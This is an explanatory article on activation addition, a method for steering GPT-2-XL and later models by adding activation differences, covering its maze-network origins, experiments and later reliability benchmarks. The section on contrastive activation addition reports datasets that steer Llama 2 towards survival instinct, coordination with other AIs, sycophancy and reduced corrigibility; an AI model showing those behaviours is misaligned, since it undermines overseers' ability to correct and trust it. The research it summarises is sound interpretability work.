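# Activation addition and the "Love minus Hate" vector in GPT-2-XL

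## How activation addition works and what it grew from

Activation addition steers a language model by changing the text it produces without retraining it. The user runs the model on two short prompts that differ in some property, subtracts one set of internal values from the other, and adds the difference back in while the model processes a third prompt. Alex Turner and colleagues demonstrated it in a May 2023 post on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." When the group added a vector computed from the prompts "Love" and "Hate", the model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They chose this example as the best of thirty samples, so typical results are less striking.

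The idea has had several names. Turner called it "algebraic value editing" in earlier posts about a maze-solving network. In August 2023 Turner, Lisa Thiergart, David Udell, Gavin Leech, Ulisse Mini and Monte MacDiarmid issued a preprint titled *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. Their summary post, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, introduced the new name "activation addition", or ActAdd. In 2024 Juan J. Vazquez joined the author list and the paper's title became *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. This version uses mainly a newer model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and no longer claims state-of-the-art results. It uses "activation engineering" as an umbrella term for any method that alters a model's internal values at run time to control its output.

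### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

GPT-2-XL processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A space is usually part of the token that follows it, so " weddings" with a space in front is a single token, while "Weddings" without one splits into "W", "edd" and "ings". The tokenizer also places an end-of-text marker before every prompt, which takes up its own position.

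The model converts each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes it through 48 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one position and one layer, for instance at the word "hate" just before layer 6. Inside a layer, an attention step moves information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse, and a feedforward step then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass.

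Those probabilities also determine a model's perplexity, the standard measure of how well it predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Experimenters measure a steered model's perplexity on ordinary text to see whether the intervention has damaged its predictions. They also use a separate scoring model to compute the perplexity of the steered output, which they call disfluency and use as a proxy for poor writing.

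### The algorithm

In Turner and colleagues' procedure, the user supplies a contrast pair (a positive prompt and a negative one), a layer *l*, an injection coefficient *c* and the prompt to steer.

1. Pad the shorter prompt of the pair on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on the positive prompt and record the activations entering layer *l* at every position. Call these h₊.
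3. Do the same with the negative prompt to get h₋.
4. Subtract, position by position, and multiply the result by *c*.
5. Run the user's prompt as far as layer *l*, add the scaled difference to its activations starting from the first position, and let the forward pass continue.

If h* stands for the activations of the user's prompt, the positions that the vector covers now hold h* + *c*(h₊ − h₋), and the rest still hold h*. For Love−Hate the authors used layer 6 and *c* = +5. The tokens line up like this:

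| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added, times 5 | marker | Love | space | | |
| Subtracted, times 5 | marker | H | ate | | |

"Love" has a space after it because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate". Without the padding, the procedure would subtract five times the "ate" activations at position 2 and add nothing to balance them. The researchers got better results with padding and suggest that it may cancel whatever the model computes at that position regardless of the text, though it cannot do so exactly, because attention lets the padded position pick up information about the "Love" before it.

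The marker at position 0 has the same activations for "Love", "Hate" and any other prompt, because a token cannot attend to the tokens after it. Subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations therefore gives exactly zero at that position.

The addition therefore alters only the activations at "I" and "hate". The model predicts its next word from the position of "because", so the vector can affect that prediction only through attention in layer 6 and later layers. Adding a vector at the end of a prompt instead strengthened the steering but often broke the grammar at the start of the completion. The researchers suspect that the model then has too little computation left to process the change.

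A toy example from the authors makes the arithmetic concrete. Pretend that each residual stream holds one number instead of 1,600, and add a " wedding" vector to the prompt "I love dogs" before layer 6 with *c* = +1, without a negative prompt for now:

| | marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| " wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Sum | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

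With *c* = +2 the additions would be −20 and 72. In both cases the value at the marker also changes, a change unrelated to weddings. Subtracting the values of a second prompt removes it. A prompt of a single space also has −10 at the marker, so the difference there is −10 − (−10) = 0. If the space itself has the value 6, the paired vector is 0 and 30, and the steered prompt's values are −10, 50, 35, 5. Pairing also mattered in practice. "Love" alone, added at layer 6 with a coefficient of +10, produced rather unloving text.

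Ordinary prompting is a special case of the same scheme. Adding a prompt's embeddings at layer 0, with a coefficient of +1, to residual streams full of zeros gives a normal run on that prompt. Activation addition also lets the user choose a later layer and any coefficient, including fractions and negative numbers, which prompting does not allow.

Activation addition computes its vector without optimization, but users still have to choose the other settings. Turner and colleagues chose the coefficient and layer with a simple grid search, usually over coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. They also tried contrast pairs by hand until some worked, often within minutes. The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through an API generally do not give.

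### Earlier and parallel work

Researchers did arithmetic on learned representations of meaning before the transformer was invented. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks on word prediction and found that the resulting word vectors, known as word2vec, roughly satisfied equations such as queen ≈ king + (woman − man) and Paris ≈ France + (Madrid − Spain). Researchers then did similar arithmetic on image generators' internal codes for pictures. In 2016, Tom White subtracted the average code for faces without a smile from the average code for smiling faces, producing a "smile vector" that added a smile to other faces.

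White also found that a naive smile vector made faces less masculine, because women in the photo collection smiled more often than men. White had to balance the sexes before averaging. Subtraction captures every difference between the two sides, including unintended ones. Activation addition is vulnerable to this problem because it relies on a single contrast pair, while later methods average over many.

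Most earlier methods for steering language models searched for a vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization also used to train the models. Plug and Play Language Models, by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues (2020), adjusted the language model's stored attention values during generation, guided by a separate model of the desired attribute. Nishant Subramani and colleagues (2022), who coined the term "steering vector", froze a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and optimized a random starting vector until adding it made the model output one chosen sentence. They could change the sentiment of sentences by adding and subtracting such vectors, but each vector needed its own optimization run. Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2023) edited facts in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J by adding an optimized vector at a single position.

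Turner's group replaced the optimizer's search for a vector with a subtraction between the activations from two forward passes. This takes less compute, and they also thought it was more informative. An optimizer can search the whole space for any vector that works, but the difference between the "Love" and "Hate" activations can only work if the model's activations already have some suitable structure.

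Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, inference-time intervention, in 2023 to make a model's answers more truthful. It trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, and uses them to decide where to intervene. Turner and colleagues note that Li's method adds the same vector at every position and needs dozens of examples, while theirs adds different vectors at a few positions and needs as few as two prompts. An abstract on a co-author's website calls activation addition "the first?" alignment method without training data or gradient descent. The question mark is justified because subtracting activations was already familiar from work on images, and adding vectors to a language model was familiar from Subramani's work. The new part was combining the two with one pair of ordinary prompts as the only input.

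### The maze-solving network

The "Love" vector grew directly out of work on a much smaller system. Turner, under the username TurnTrout, collected the posts about it in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, a sequence dated 20 April 2023. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) followed in October. It studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese always lay in the 5×5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right anyway.

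The team worked at a point about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids of 16×16, or 32,768 numbers. To get a "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, ran it again on the same maze without the cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, this just restores the activations of the maze without cheese. At every other square the network's input is different, so that result is no longer guaranteed, but the subtraction still made the mouse tend to ignore the cheese. In 100 mazes, the team looked at the fork where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The median probability of turning towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Subtracting random numbers of similar size made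 the mouse's movements incoherent instead, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the activations.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. The team had first guessed that the vector encoded a general motivation to seek cheese, so adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. They later came to think that subtracting the vector hides cheese at a particular place from the network. On this reading, adding the vector does little because the network already registers the cheese. Mini and colleagues found support for this when they compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese, which produced the same behavior in some mazes but not all. The reading also fits the finding that a vector from one maze worked in another with quite different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position.

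The "top-right vector" came from Peli Grietzer's observation that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the corner when an open path led all the way there. Turner edited a maze to open such a path, ran the network on both versions, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. Turner had estimated a 30% chance that this first attempt would work. Adding the vector pulled the mouse into the corner in a range of mazes, including ones where it normally stopped short, but it often had little effect in small mazes. In one maze, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and 1 had a strong one. The effect at 5 was not much stronger than at 1, and a coefficient of 20 pushed the mouse down and left wherever it stood.

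This vector transferred between mazes better than the cheese vector did, though with some odd failures. A vector taken from maze 0 sent the mouse to the top-right corner in maze 2, but in maze 28 it produced something closer to "go up, then right". A vector from a tiny maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one. Like the cheese vector, the top-right vector worked in only one direction, and subtracting it did not make the mouse avoid the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the top right and that the vector raises it. The failed subtraction is hard to reconcile with that, because lowering a priority ought to have some effect, and Turner had no explanation for it.

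Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same forward pass made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. The evidence for this is a set of example mazes, and the paper's heading says only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere. The cheese-vector technique was tested more widely. Langosco's group had trained 15 networks, each with the cheese placed in a different region, and Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the technique would work on at least 7 of the 14 others. It worked on nearly all of them. It failed on the network trained with the cheese always in the corner square, which never went out of its way for cheese anyway, and the 2×2 network was borderline because it rarely did.

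These results led Turner to the "algebraic value editing conjecture", which held that deep properties of a model, such as how nice it is, could be changed by taking the difference in activations between prompts that do and do not elicit the property and adding it to later runs. Turner initially put the probability that this would work quickly in language models at 60%, lowered it to 35% on 4 March 2023 after other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later. Language was a harder test in one respect. The maze vectors came from pairs of nearly identical mazes, and the team mostly applied them in the maze they came from. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector came from two bare words and had to work inside sentences that were not in the prompts used to make it.

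## What the authors' own experiments found

GPT-2-XL responded to steering vectors made from many kinds of prompts, from single words to whole sentences. Turner and colleagues at first presented mainly sample completions, with some controls and measurements, and added larger tests in later versions of the paper. Most of the tests for side effects concern one topic, weddings.

### Demonstrations

In a more typical sample than the famous one, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a coward", and the model with the Love−Hate vector continued it with "you're a wonderful person". The researchers generated three completions for each demonstration and showed the most compelling one, except for the opening example, which they chose from thirty because they wanted a striking reversal without profanity. The table gives some of the other examples.

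| Contrast pair | Layer | Coefficient | Prompt | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6 | +15 | "I want to kill you because you're such a" | "great actor" |
| "Bush did 9/11 because" − spaces | 23 | +1 | "Barack Obama was born in" | "a secret CIA prison" |
| "I talk about weddings constantly" − "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | +4 | "I went up to my friend and said" | a promise to discuss "the wedding in this episode" of a show |
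| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | +10 | "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" | "the Vatican" |

The group searched for contrast pairs that worked, and dropped one of twelve finished demonstrations because its first three completions were unimpressive. But they fixed the sampling settings in advance, then asked an outside researcher who did not know those settings to find good ones for the unsteered model. *Activation Addition* reports that all the demonstrations still worked with the researcher's settings.

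The group published all three completions for the Eiffel Tower. The unsteered model placed the tower in Paris each time. The steered model directed visitors to the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans. The vector stopped the model from placing the tower in Paris but did not reliably make it choose Rome. Slight variations on the prompt worked much less well.

Some steered text repeated wording from the contrast pair. In a story about a rock flying towards a child, steered with "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus "I talk about people getting hurt", the rock "was never talked about". The wedding completions also repeated "talk about weddings". This puzzled the researchers, who had expected little information about individual words to remain at layer 20.

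The group also applied Love−Hate at layer 6 and a wedding vector at layer 15 in the same run. Based on brief tests, they report that such combinations "sometimes" work.

### Failures

Other vectors that looked equally promising failed. When the group replaced "Hate" with a blank prompt, at layer 10 and a coefficient of +3, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk". The group searched for about an hour without finding a vector that made the model write in French. Subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced an English passage in which "appelle" is a mare. "Anger" − "Calm" worked at layer 20 with a coefficient of +10, but " anger" − "calm" in lowercase had little effect, even though the two vectors were similar in size.

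The researchers could not use a vector to give the model a conditional instruction. They took the activations for a sentence meaning "whenever I say the word goose, I follow it with a scream" and subtracted those for "I can say goose". When they added the resulting vector on a prompt about geese in New York's parks, the output broke down into fragments such as "I'm gonna die".

For unexplained reasons, the "Anger" − "Calm" vector left the text readable at a coefficient of +2,000, though not obviously angrier, while the vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation ruined the text at only +100. Layer normalization explains why +2,000 is possible at all. GPT-2-XL rescales the vector at every position to a fixed length before each attention and feedforward step, so at +2,000 later layers receive a vector of that length pointing almost entirely in the steering direction.

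Normalization does not explain why +100 failed, and the group found no other explanation. They did not test whether it matters how much of the prompt each vector covers. "Anger" and "Calm" are two tokens each, so their vector overwhelmed only two positions in a three-sentence prompt, while the wedding vector overwhelmed most of an eight-word prompt.

Some of the demonstrations also failed on another model, Llama-13B. Love−Hate and the praise vector worked there, but the model still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, still wrote that the rock hit the child, and produced "a very lucky person" with the anger vector. The group had reused the layers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, so better settings might have made some of these work. The wedding results carried over to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

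### Ruling out simpler explanations

The group tested whether a steering vector works merely by disturbing the model, and whether it works by acting like an extra word in the prompt.

At a coefficient of +10, the "Anger" − "Calm" vector is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to. After normalization, it makes up roughly nine-tenths of the next layer's input at those positions. For comparison, the researchers added random vectors scaled to the same length at each position. At the +1 length, they saw no change in the kind of text the model wrote. At the +10 length, the text changed in odd ways, such as using female pronouns for Shrek, but remained about as coherent as before.

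They also ran dozens of prompts and used KL divergence to measure how far each vector moved the next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The anger vector generally moved the probabilities less than a random vector of the same length. Its effect on the text therefore depends on its direction, not only on its size.

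If the vector acted like an extra word, the model's processing of "Anger" and "Calm" in the first 20 layers should hardly matter. To test this, the researchers took the difference between the two words' embeddings, the vectors that enter the model before any layer has processed them, and added it at layer 20. The completions were no angrier than usual. The difference recorded just before layer 2 made some completions angrier, while others stayed friendly. Early activations are smaller, so the researchers enlarged this vector about 2.9 times to match the length of the one recorded at layer 20. That helped, but its effect still seemed weaker. They concluded that layers 2 to 19 add something useful for steering. They judged the results by reading sample completions, and the layer-2 effect depended on the prompt. It appeared after "I think you're a" but hardly at all after "I think you're".

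In a second test, the researchers asked GPT-4 for separate summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries and split both into sentences. They compared adding the " weddings" − " " vector at layer 16, with a coefficient of +1, to putting "weddings" in front of each sentence. The table shows perplexity divided by the unmodified model's, so values below 1 mean better predictions.

| | Steering vector | The word "weddings" in front |
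|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Shipping sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Adding the extra word to the prompt and adding the vector improved the model's predictions of wedding sentences by about the same amount. The extra word raised perplexity on shipping sentences by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the two methods work differently. The group pointed out that it is weak evidence on whether steering is better than prompting, because nobody would prompt that way. A sensible user would write something like "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot."

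The extra-word explanation fits one situation well. When the researchers added a " wedding" vector at the last word of "I went up to my friend and said", the model's most likely next tokens included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". These make no sense after "said", but a commenter on the post noticed that they naturally follow "wedding", as if that word had replaced "said". In a related comparison over 100 completions for each position, moving the vector from the start of the prompt to the end raised the average number of wedding words from 0.70 to 0.87, but as usual made the text less coherent.

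The group also tried adding only part of a wedding vector, and never explained the results. The number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as they included more of the vector, though Turner had thought it 75% likely that removing half of its 1,600 numbers would destroy its effect. On the friend prompt, the first 1,120 numbers worked better than all 1,600. On five other prompts, wedding words appeared only when the group included at least 60% of the numbers.

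### Topic steering and its side effects

The wedding vector had narrow effects on single predictions. After "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the vector at layer 16 made " wedding" the most probable next token. That token contributed 0.781 to the KL divergence, and the next largest contribution was 0.024, from " br", the first part of "bridal".

For a larger test, the researchers sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. Half of the documents contained at least one of nine wedding-related words. With the vector at layer 16 and a coefficient of +1, perplexity fell by about 4% on documents where these words made up around 3% of the text and stayed level on documents without them. In a smaller sample of 500 documents, the probability of "bride" rose about fivefold on average. Most of the other tokens with large increases also related to weddings,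 but the exceptions included "OG" and "08", which increased for no clear reason.

These perplexity tests exclude the model's predictions at the positions where the vector is added, although the vector distorts those predictions. The researchers justify the exclusion by arguing that users never sample text from those positions. This is reasonable for judging generated text, but the results do not show that the vector leaves every prediction intact.

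To measure how often the model would write about weddings, the group added " weddings" − " " with a coefficient of +1 to the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". They generated 200 completions for each layer and counted those with at least one word from the list of wedding-related words. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained one, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect was present at the first layer and declined after layer 6.

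The strongest topic effect (a 90% success rate) and the near-absence of side effects on perplexity were found at different layers. On the GPT-4 summaries, adding the vector before layer 9 made the shipping sentences harder to predict, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was inserting wedding words regardless of context. Adding it at layers 10 to 17 improved predictions on wedding sentences without this side effect. At layer 6, larger coefficients sharply raised perplexity on text unrelated to weddings, while at layer 16 the damage appeared only above about +3. The researchers acknowledge that some of their demonstrations, which used larger coefficients, probably did degrade the model.

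Other vectors gave less clear-cut results. The researchers tested a " worst" vector on 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. As intended, it lowered perplexity most on the negative reviews, but from layer 4 onwards it also did so on the neutral and positive ones. In a later test with a range of single-word topics and a coefficient of +2, GPT-4o-mini judged whether completions were about the target topic. Relevance rose by 5 to 25%, far less than the figure for weddings might suggest.

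The group also checked factual knowledge with ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences with a missing final word, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove" (water). They recorded how often the right word was among the model's top K predictions, for K up to 100. The results were almost the same with and without the wedding vector. GPT-2-XL's first choice was right only about a tenth of the time in either case. One-word recall is a narrow test of ability, and the researchers did not examine effects on reasoning.

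### Love−Hate on benchmarks and the withdrawn claim

All these tests of side effects used topic words or "worst". The group tested Love−Hate separately, on models larger than GPT-2-XL, to see how well it reduced toxicity and reversed sentiment. The October 2024 version of *Activation Addition* claims state-of-the-art results on both.

The toxicity tests used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead models to produce offensive continuations, and scored the output with the Perspective API, an automated service. Love−Hate reduced the average score from .134 to .112 on OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and from .114 to .108 on LLaMA-3-8B. The sentiment tests measured how often the models continued IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment. On LLaMA-3, the share of negative reviews with a positive continuation rose from .417 to .669, the highest figure in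 the comparison.

The other results support the sentiment claim less strongly than that number does. In steering from negative to positive on OPT, activation addition scored .564, while PREADD, a method by Jonathan Pei and colleagues that adjusts the model's output probabilities, scored .624. From positive to negative, activation addition scored .432 on OPT and .268 on LLaMA-3, well below PREADD's .631 on OPT. Activation addition produced more fluent text, with a disfluency of 20.95 on OPT for the negative reviews, against 67.1 for PREADD.

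Even that comparison was uneven. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability, which tends to produce safe, predictable text, whereas the figures they took from other researchers came from sampling over the full distribution.

The later version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, withdrew the claim on the grounds that stronger methods had appeared and standardized tests showed no consistent advantage. The new experiments sampled from the full distribution, used an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model throughout, and added a second toxicity test based on posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. The group added the Love−Hate vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of +3. In every test, the best competing method was language model arithmetic (combining the outputs of several models) with an added classifier. Each table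 cell gives the result, with disfluency in brackets.

| Test | Unsteered | Activation addition | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | .127 (16.0) | .101 (20.4) | .090 (16.1) |
| Toxicity, /pol/ (lower is better) | .323 (19.3) | .305 (48.0) | .205 (18.7) |
| Sentiment, positive to negative (higher is better) | .207 (17.2) | .395 (29.2) | .471 (17.0) |
| Sentiment, negative to positive (higher is better) | .200 (18.5) | .349 (29.3) | .459 (17.5) |

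The Love−Hate vector clearly has an effect. It nearly doubled the rate of sentiment reversal and beat a plain prompt, which achieved .265 and .246. It ranked third of the six methods on RealToxicityPrompts. On /pol/ it ranked last, and disfluency more than doubled.

Activation addition also had the worst disfluency in all four tests. It had lost its earlier advantage over PREADD, scoring about 29 on the sentiment tests while PREADD scored about 19. The change in sampling may partly explain this, but the scoring model had also changed. In the October version, the researchers had argued that some loss of fluency is unavoidable because a review that suddenly changes its opinion is unlikely text. That cannot explain much of the loss here, because the best rival method reversed more reviews and produced slightly more fluent text than the unsteered model.

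## Later tests of reliability and comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Within months, Turner and others had replaced the single contrast pair with hundreds. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) named this version contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a computational linguistics conference. Researchers often cite the conference version as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) because Nina Panickssery published it under the name Rimsky.

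Most later criticism of steering rests on tests of CAA or of vectors trained by optimization. CAA's problems probably affect activation addition with a single pair too, because CAA averages over many pairs, which should make its vectors more reliable. But these tests do not show that directly.

### Averaging over many contrast pairs

Each CAA contrast pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive prompt ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative prompt with the letter for "no". If a(p, c) stands for the activations at the position of answer letter c after question p, at a chosen layer, the steering vector is

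v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where the sum runs over all questions in the dataset D. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so the subtraction removes most of what the model computes about the question itself. Averaging then reduces whatever is peculiar to one question, such as slang. Unlike activation addition, CAA adds the same vector, times a coefficient, at every position after the user's prompt, so it acts on each token the model writes.

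Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions safely. They also wrote system prompts, instructions placed before the conversation, telling the model to show each behavior. The table gives the average probability the 13B model assigned to the answer matching the behavior, over 50 questions not used to build the vector. The vector's coefficient was +1 or −1.

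| Behavior | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | System prompt alone | System prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | .20 | .22 | .39 | .34 | .54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals) | .45 | .57 | .83 | .79 | .93 |
| Hallucination | .42 | .54 | .78 | .52 | .87 |
| Myopia (preferring a small reward now) | .44 | .49 | .66 | .81 | .94 |
| Survival instinct | .28 | .35 | .63 | .52 | .78 |
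| Sycophancy | .56 | .63 | .60 | .67 | .63 |
| Refusal | .56 | .78 | .86 | .95 | .92 |

Adding the vector raised the probability of every behavior except sycophancy. The vector worked better than the system prompt on four of the seven behaviors, and combining them worked better than using either alone on five. For sycophancy and refusal, the system prompt worked best without the vector. The researchers tried several prompts but acknowledge that better ones may exist.

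They also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions and had GPT-4 rate its free-form answers on a ten-point scale. Fine-tuning raised the rating more than the vector did on five of the seven behaviors. For corrigibility, the rating rose from 2.82 to 6.49 with fine-tuning, 4.70 with the vector, and 7.28 with both. One exception was sycophancy, where the fine-tuned model learned to pick sycophantic answers but did not become sycophantic in free text, while the vector raised the rating from 0.58 to 1.26. Some combinations scored lower than fine-tuning alone. For example, adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its rating from 5.34 to 4.42. The group had not optimized the fine-tuning settings and expected the vector to add less if they did.

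The group tested whether steering damaged the 13B model's general abilities, using questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cut down to two options each. The model gave the right answer an average probability of .63 without steering and between .57 and .65 with it. The group reported no significant effect. But guessing would score .50, so the largest drop, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

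### How often steering goes the wrong way

A steering vector can improve results on average and still backfire on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined individual inputs in 40 datasets, most of them about a model's opinions, personality or attitude to its own goals. The experiments mainly used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

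For each question, they subtracted the undesired answer's logit from the desired answer's logit. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They did this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to +1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and used its slope as their measure of steerability. If the difference is −1 without steering, 0 at a coefficient of +0.5 and 1 at +1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

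Every dataset contained some inputs with a negative slope, and in several datasets they made up almost half. Some behaviors hardly responded to steering. The researchers checked whether they had used the wrong layer for the worst datasets, and found that the best layer was almost always the one they had chosen.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The vectors worked better for some formats than others, even though the researchers had shuffled the options so that the desired answer was equally often A and B, and equally often "Yes" and "No" where those were the choices. Steering was more effective when the desired answer was B on a dataset about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals, and when it was A on a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. Across datasets, the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". On many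 datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

Tan's group then tested vectors made under a neutral prompt with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets as before, with a rank correlation of .89 for Llama and .69 for Qwen, although the effect was weaker on average. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

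Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model. The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, yet the rank correlation between their steerability scores was .77. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which Tan and colleagues chose for their objectivity, relying on earlier findings that multiple-choice results generally agree with free-form behavior.

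### When the activation differences disagree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering works much better on some datasets than on others. They applied CAA to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 contrast pairs per vector and 500 test questions. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

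Their main explanation concerns the activation differences that CAA averages to produce a steering vector. They measured how closely each difference aligns with that vector using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and two contrast pairs gave the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences were instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average would be (1, 0), which points in the same direction. But each difference would have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so it would describe neither pair's direction well.

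Datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. A related measure, of how well the positive and negative activations separated, also predicted success. To calculate it, the researchers projected the activations onto the line through the two groups' averages, then divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread around them. The groups were clearly separate along this line on datasets that steered well but overlapped on those that steered poorly.

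These are correlations across datasets on one model. They fit the idea that a behavior steers badly when the model does not represent it along one consistent direction, but poorly chosen questions could also scatter the differences. Braun's group also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. No format clearly outperformed the others, even though vectors made from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

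Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), also compared steering vectors from small random samples of pairs with a vector from 500 pairs. Most datasets needed about 100 pairs to exceed a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the datasets that steered best needed the fewest. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely from one sample to the next. Activation addition uses only one pair, so its users cannot check for low agreement between pairs as a warning sign.

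In 2025, Yixiong Hao and colleagues found that contrastive steering was reliable only on inputs similar to those used to make the vector. *Steering off Course*, also from 2025, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many of the models showed no improvement.

### AxBench

These reliability tests don't measure whether a user would do better with a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the options directly on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated request. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, with 144 training examples per concept.

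A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating greatly reduces it. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An answer that contains the concept but ignores the request therefore scores 0. For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

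| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction, written by another language model, before the request | .894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | .741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all of the model's weights | .676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | .615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer | .543 |
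| Difference-in-means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | .239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a direction that a separate network found without labeled examples | .165 |

The figure for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model, where prompting averaged about 0.71. Prompting was much further ahead on the larger model, at 1.07.

Difference-in-means, the method in this comparison most similar to CAA and activation addition, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Its positive and negative texts answer different requests, so their average difference may include more unrelated content than closely matched pairs would produce. The same vectors were excellent at recognizing concepts in text, ranking a passage with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly more often than prompting did. Finding a direction that tracks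 a concept was evidently much easier than using it to control the model's writing.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the low score for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features that someone then has to interpret. They chose and labeled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score. Wu's group had itself attributed part of the poor result to shallow labels. LoRA was still well behind prompting on AxBench, so the new result narrows the gap between sparse autoencoders and prompting but doesn't close it.

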